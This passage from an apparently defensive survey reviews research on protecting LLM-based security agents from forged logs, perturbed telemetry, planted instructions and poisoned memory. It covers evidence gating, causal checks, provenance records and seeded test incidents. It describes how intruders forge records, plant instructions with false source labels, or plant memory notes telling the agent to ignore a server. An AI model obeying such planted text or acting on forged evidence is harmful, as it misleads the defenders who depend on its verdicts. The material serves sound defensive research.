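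A suggested step without a match stays in the reconstruction as a lead but adds a penalty, which is larger if the step doesn't resemble a known attack technique or if its timing is unusual. When the total penalty exceeds a limit, HunterAgent stops and reports insufficient evidence. Zhao and colleagues set the limit by removing single steps from records of harmless activity and measuring the penalty for restoring them.

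The table gives results for 11 simulated intrusions in a public dataset from 32 Windows computers, with GPT-4o as the model. Precision is the share of reconstructed steps that really happened, and recall is the share of real steps that HunterAgent recovered.

| Condition | Precision | Recall | Stopped for lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of logs missing | 93.1% | 88.4% | 2.9% |
| 30% missing | 90.4% | 81.5% | 15.3% |
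| 50% missing | 87.2% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| 70% missing | 84.0% | 27.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% missing, plus forged network records | 81.7% | 80.4% | 17.1% |
| 30% missing, plus forged network records and 30% of process records dropped | 76.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |

When logs were missing, HunterAgent recovered fewer steps and stopped more often, so an analyst would know that evidence was incomplete. An analyst would get much less warning of forged records, which raised the share of wrong steps from 9.6% to 18.3% but raised the share of investigations that stopped by less than two percentage points. The forger in this test knew how HunterAgent worked and wrote network records to match steps that never happened.

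The software check still helped a great deal. With 30% of the logs missing, a GPT-4o agent with equivalent search tools but no separate check reached only 46.0% precision on the same dataset.

HunterAgent depends on at least one independent source of telemetry remaining outside the intruder's control. An intruder who controls the core of the operating system may be able to erase all the relevant records, in which case HunterAgent can only stop. HunterAgent also starts only from an alert that another system has rated serious, so it never runs if a manipulated triage agent closes that alert.

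### Causal checks against Shadow-Jitter

HunterAgent looks for a record that matches a particular step. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead propose learning which events normally cause which others. They want to counter what they call Shadow-Jitter, in which an intruder makes small changes to telemetry so that each reading stays plausible but the apparent causes are wrong. In simplified notation, the intruder adds an error e_t to the true readings T_t:

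T′_t = T_t + e_t, with ‖e_t‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖e_t‖ is the size of the error and ε is its upper limit. The definition also limits what share of telemetry channels the intruder can alter, how long they can delay a record, and how much historical data they can poison.

The proposed defence, C-MADF, learns a graph of causes and effects from past telemetry. A burst of network traffic without any program activity to cause it would contradict the graph. C-MADF also uses the graph to restrict the order of an investigation, so that it can't go from an alert to containment without collecting evidence. Two policies then assess each step, one trained to stop threats and the other to oppose unjustified disruption. A person decides when they disagree too much. Both policies are small neural networks, not language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about LLM agents.

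On CICIoT2023, a public dataset of attacks on connected devices, C-MADF wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detectors. It also caught 96.1% of attacks, slightly more than any of the others. Without its causal graph, C-MADF wrongly flagged 59.4% of harmless cases, far more than the three detectors, which never had such a graph. This shows that the rest of C-MADF relies on the graph, but it doesn't show how much a causal check would improve another system.

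The results don't show how much manipulation C-MADF can withstand, because the paper reports no tests at different values of ε or with different shares of altered channels. Even with a false-positive rate of 1.8%, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. The reported rates imply that the test data held about six attacks for every harmless case. If only one event in 1,000 were an attack, the same rates would make about 5% of the alarms correct. Like HunterAgent, C-MADF assumes that one trustworthy source of telemetry survives, and the paper excludes attacks on C-MADF itself.

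### Evidence before containment

An independent source is most valuable just before an agent does something disruptive. Barnes measured how often agents retrieve trusted evidence about a target before acting, called the evidence-gated action rate, and a harness could require them to do so. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes a gate that the model can't bypass. The gate would allow a change only if policy permits it, the changed system would still meet its requirements, and the evidence passes checks of its source and consistency.

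Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) built and tested a simpler version, *StateFence*, for security operations centres. StateFence blocks high-risk actions, such as isolating a machine, unless the agent cites at least two different sources. It also removes text that resembles instructions. Four models each recommended responses in 64 cases with manipulated evidence. StateFence reduced the number of recommendations that were unsafe or included no useful action from 23 of 256 without a defence to six. The test can't show how much of the improvement came from the two-source rule, because the filter was also active.

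The improvement was larger in alert triage, where wrong severity labels fell from 109 to 24 of 256. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares count every wrong label on manipulated evidence as a successful attack, even if the model would have made the same mistake on clean evidence. A better measure is the share of paired cases in which the model was right on the clean version and wrong on the manipulated one. This share fell from 19–25% to 2–6%, depending on the model.

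Some of that improvement may not carry over to other attacks. StateFence has fixed rules that override the model's label, such as one that rates an encoded PowerShell command on a finance computer as high severity. Such rules work well when the test contains the situations they were written for.

The two-source rule counts the cited source identifiers but doesn't check whether the sources support the action or are independent of each other. On the billing server, the website's log and the list of running processes would count as two sources even though one intruder controls both. A stricter rule could require at least one record from outside the suspect machine, such as one from a network sensor.

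### Tracing an action to the data behind it

Other defences look for the text that led the agent to act. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes each part of the context in turn and measures how much the model's support for a sensitive action falls. It then sanitises any untrusted passage that contributes more to the action than the user's request does. *AttriGuard* (2026) separates tool calls supported by the user's instruction from those driven by outside data.

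Measuring how strongly outside data influences an action can fail to distinguish using that data from obeying it. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice and the agent looks up her account number. The number strongly influences the payment, but the user still chose who gets the money. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed the same but one necessary detail moved from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. The paper's reconstruction of CausalArmor's score moved towards the attack side in all 24 cases, with each of two scoring models. The average shift was larger than when the action was replaced with an unauthorised one.

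AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones in the same cases. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no evidence that AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions more often. Its final review was stricter with unauthorised actions, but 57.5% of them were allowed automatically before reaching it, compared with 29.2% of authorised ones. AttriGuard did better in a separate live test with conflicting outside text, where the unauthorised outcome fell from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%.

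The problem is likely to be worse for security agents. Nobody tells a response agent in advance which server to isolate, so it has to get the name from logs and alerts. Nearly every correct containment action would therefore depend heavily on outside data. Blocking all such actions would disable the agent, but it could still respond if independent confirmation were required only for actions that depend on text an outsider could write.

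To apply that rule, the harness needs a reliable record of where the agent's data came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a harness that creates a record whenever data enters the model's context, moves into memory, passes to another agent or leads to an action. Each record contains the data's source, a trust label and a cryptographic link to the previous record, which makes later edits detectable. If an investigator finds a forged log entry, these records could show which summaries, stored memories and actions depended on it.

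The same paper tested the records on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with deliberate faults. The faults included planted instructions with false source labels, and approvals that an agent reused after its system had returned to an earlier state.

| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard activity traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
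| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

When the researchers removed the links between pieces of data, they could identify the step at fault in 48.3% of faulty runs, down from 98.3%. Each full record typically took only 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds to write, although checks that call a model take longer.

The 98.3% is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose faults that the records were designed to capture. Zero false alarms in 120 harmless runs is consistent with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 2.5%. More importantly, the records show where data came from but not whether it is true. An entry the intruder forged on the billing server would still be correctly labeled "billing server log". The harness also has to assign the label itself, because an attacker can write a false source into the text.

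In their position paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators also look for documents that repeatedly appear before safety violations, log when one step's output becomes the next step's input, and note whether outside text sits at the end of the prompt, where a model may be more likely to follow it. The paper reports no measurements of these signals, so their false-alarm rates are unknown.

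### Refusals and stalls

If the model refuses or stalls on an alert, for example by declining to analyse a malware file, the alert should stay open until another check produces a verdict. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes a limit on refusals, along with other sources of information and a restricted mode that the agent can fall back on. It also recommends measuring how often refusals halt the work and how long the agent takes to do something useful. These measurements would reveal an attack that disrupts the agent without changing its verdicts.

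An agent should stop when it lacks evidence, but an agent that always stops is useless. The survey suggests this score:

StopScore = P(stop | too little evidence) − P(stop | enough evidence)

In its hypothetical example, an agent stops in 42 of 50 cases with too little evidence and in 6 of 50 with enough. The score is the difference between the two rates, 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72. An agent that sent every case to a person would score zero because the two rates would be equal.

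By counting repeated actions that produce no new evidence, the harness can detect some stalls, like those of the ATOBench agents whose working exploits appeared to fail. Limiting these repetitions would reduce wasted effort, but difficult tasks also involve repetition when there is no tampering, so reaching the limit should prompt a review and not be treated as proof of tampering.

To keep escalated cases from overwhelming analysts, the C-MADF paper suggests grouping cases with the same apparent cause, putting the riskiest first and limiting how many each analyst receives in a given period. The paper doesn't test this on analysts. The limit could help an intruder whose case looks minor enough to wait, so a delayed case should still trigger automatic checks that take little compute, such as a search for the same account on other machines.

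### Seeded incidents

All these checks can miss a manipulation that produces a plausible verdict. A defender can look for such failures by inserting known attacks into the agent's work and checking whether it reports them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends controlled fault tests because real incidents are rare and costly. The C-MADF paper suggests testing updated models on both known attacks and known harmless cases, which would also expose an agent that reports everything as an attack. Neither paper measures how well such tests detect manipulation.

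Suppose manipulation causes the agent to miss 12% of seeded attacks, and each miss is independent of the others. The agent reports any one seed with probability 0.88, so the chance that it reports all n is 0.88ⁿ. For at least a 95% chance of seeing a miss, the defender needs

1 − 0.88ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.88) ≈ 23.4

The defender therefore needs 24 seeds, which give a 95.3% chance of at least one miss. Rarer failures require many more seeds, and the defender would need 149 if manipulation hid only 2% of cases.

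Seeds should cover different attacks, machines and sources of data so that their results are more independent. If the 24 seeds are copies of one attack on one server, the manipulation may hide either all of them or none. In that extreme case, if each seed still has a 12% chance of being hidden, the chance of seeing at least one miss is also only 12%.

A miss also doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the agent. An agent that misses 10% of attacks without any manipulation has a 92% chance of missing at least one of 24. The defender should first measure the agent's normal miss rate on similar seeds, or use attacks that the agent reliably reports under clean conditions.

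The seeds must also resemble real attacks closely enough for the manipulation to affect them. If an intruder has planted a false note in the agent's memory telling it to ignore the billing server, a seed on the mail server may not expose the manipulation. If the intruder forges evidence only for the real intrusion, the agent will still handle ordinary seeds elsewhere correctly. To test for this, the defender has to add forged evidence to some seeds and compare the results with those from the same incidents without it.

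Obvious seeds can give false reassurance, because an intruder who recognises them can leave them alone and an agent that recognises them may investigate more carefully than usual. Seeds should arrive through the normal alert system with realistic timing and background activity, and the list identifying them should stay where neither the agent nor an intruder is likely to read it. The harness must also intercept any containment command that a seed prompts, or the test could disconnect a working server.
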